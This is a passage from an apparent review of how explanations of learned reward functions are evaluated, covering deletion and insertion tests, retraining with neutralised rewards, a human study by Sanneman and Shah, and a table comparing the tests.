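Blocks also depend on one another. Kim and Park took 52 pairs of blocks that seemed to need each other in a first set of runs and measured their effect again in new runs. Having both blocks raised the success rate by 0.18 more than the sum of their separate effects. Tests that remove one moment at a time would misjudge such pairs, as with the key and the treasure chest. The study covers one policy in one simulator, and the phases of each task come from a single successful run.

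There are two ways to apply this design to a learned reward function, and the studies above use neither. The easier one removes the highlighted steps from a segment and rescores the segment with the reward model. This tests what the score depends on, but if the return is a plain sum of the model's per-step rewards, those rewards already give the result.

The more ambitious experiment changes the reward function itself. The researcher would replace the reward in the highlighted states with a neutral value, train a new agent and see whether it behaves differently. For insertion, only the highlighted states would keep their reward. This would show which rewards shape behaviour, which is often what people auditing a reward most want to know. But each deletion would need a whole training run instead of a single attempt at a task, so 2,688 of them would be impractical in most environments. The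 choice of neutral value also matters. Where an agent can end an episode early, replacing rewards with 0 may change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

### Tests with people

An explanation of a learned reward could pass every test used so far and still be useless to its readers. Towers and colleagues tested explanations on people, but those explanations were about agents rather than rewards. Wehner and colleagues explained a learned reward, but they used a neural network in place of human readers.

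In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared several ways of explaining reward functions with few or many features. They assessed how well people understood the rewards and how much effort this took. As the number of features grew, people understood less and reported a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, although complete or nearly complete information raised the workload. Abstractions, which summarise the reward, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

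The rewards in this research were linear, so a list with one number for each named feature states the whole reward function. A neural reward model has no such list. The study therefore shows how well people understand an explanation already known to be correct, but doesn't address how to produce one. Its results still raise doubts about methods that list many terms. If people struggle with longer lists of exact, clearly named features, they are unlikely to understand the 192 loosely named ones that a reward model built on a sparse autoencoder can use for a single text.

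The table sets the tests side by side. "Truth assumed" is the answer that a test takes as correct.

| Test | Question it answers | Truth assumed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with hidden rewards (Early and colleagues) | Did the model learn the right reward for each step? | the reward that generated the labels | marks down equivalent rewards; grades the model more than the explanation |
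| Blame ratios (Low and colleagues) | Does blame fall near the violation and away from harmless steps? | the hidden cost and the moment it crosses the limit | an even spread is a low bar; labels already reveal the rough timing |
| Removal from expert data (Zhang and Kashima) | Which states does an imitator need to see? | the imitator's return | never uses the reward; the random control leaves neighbouring steps in place |
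| Deletion and insertion with new runs (Kim and Park) | Which inputs does a policy need to succeed? | success at the task | explains a policy; the same replacement produces and grades the ranking |
| A network as the reader (Wehner and colleagues) | Can a learner predict the reward from the explanations? | the output of the learned reward function | a network may need different explanations from a person |
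| Human readers (Sanneman and Shah) | Do people understand a reward from its explanation? | a linear reward known to the experimenters | leaves out neural rewards, where finding the explanation is the hard part |
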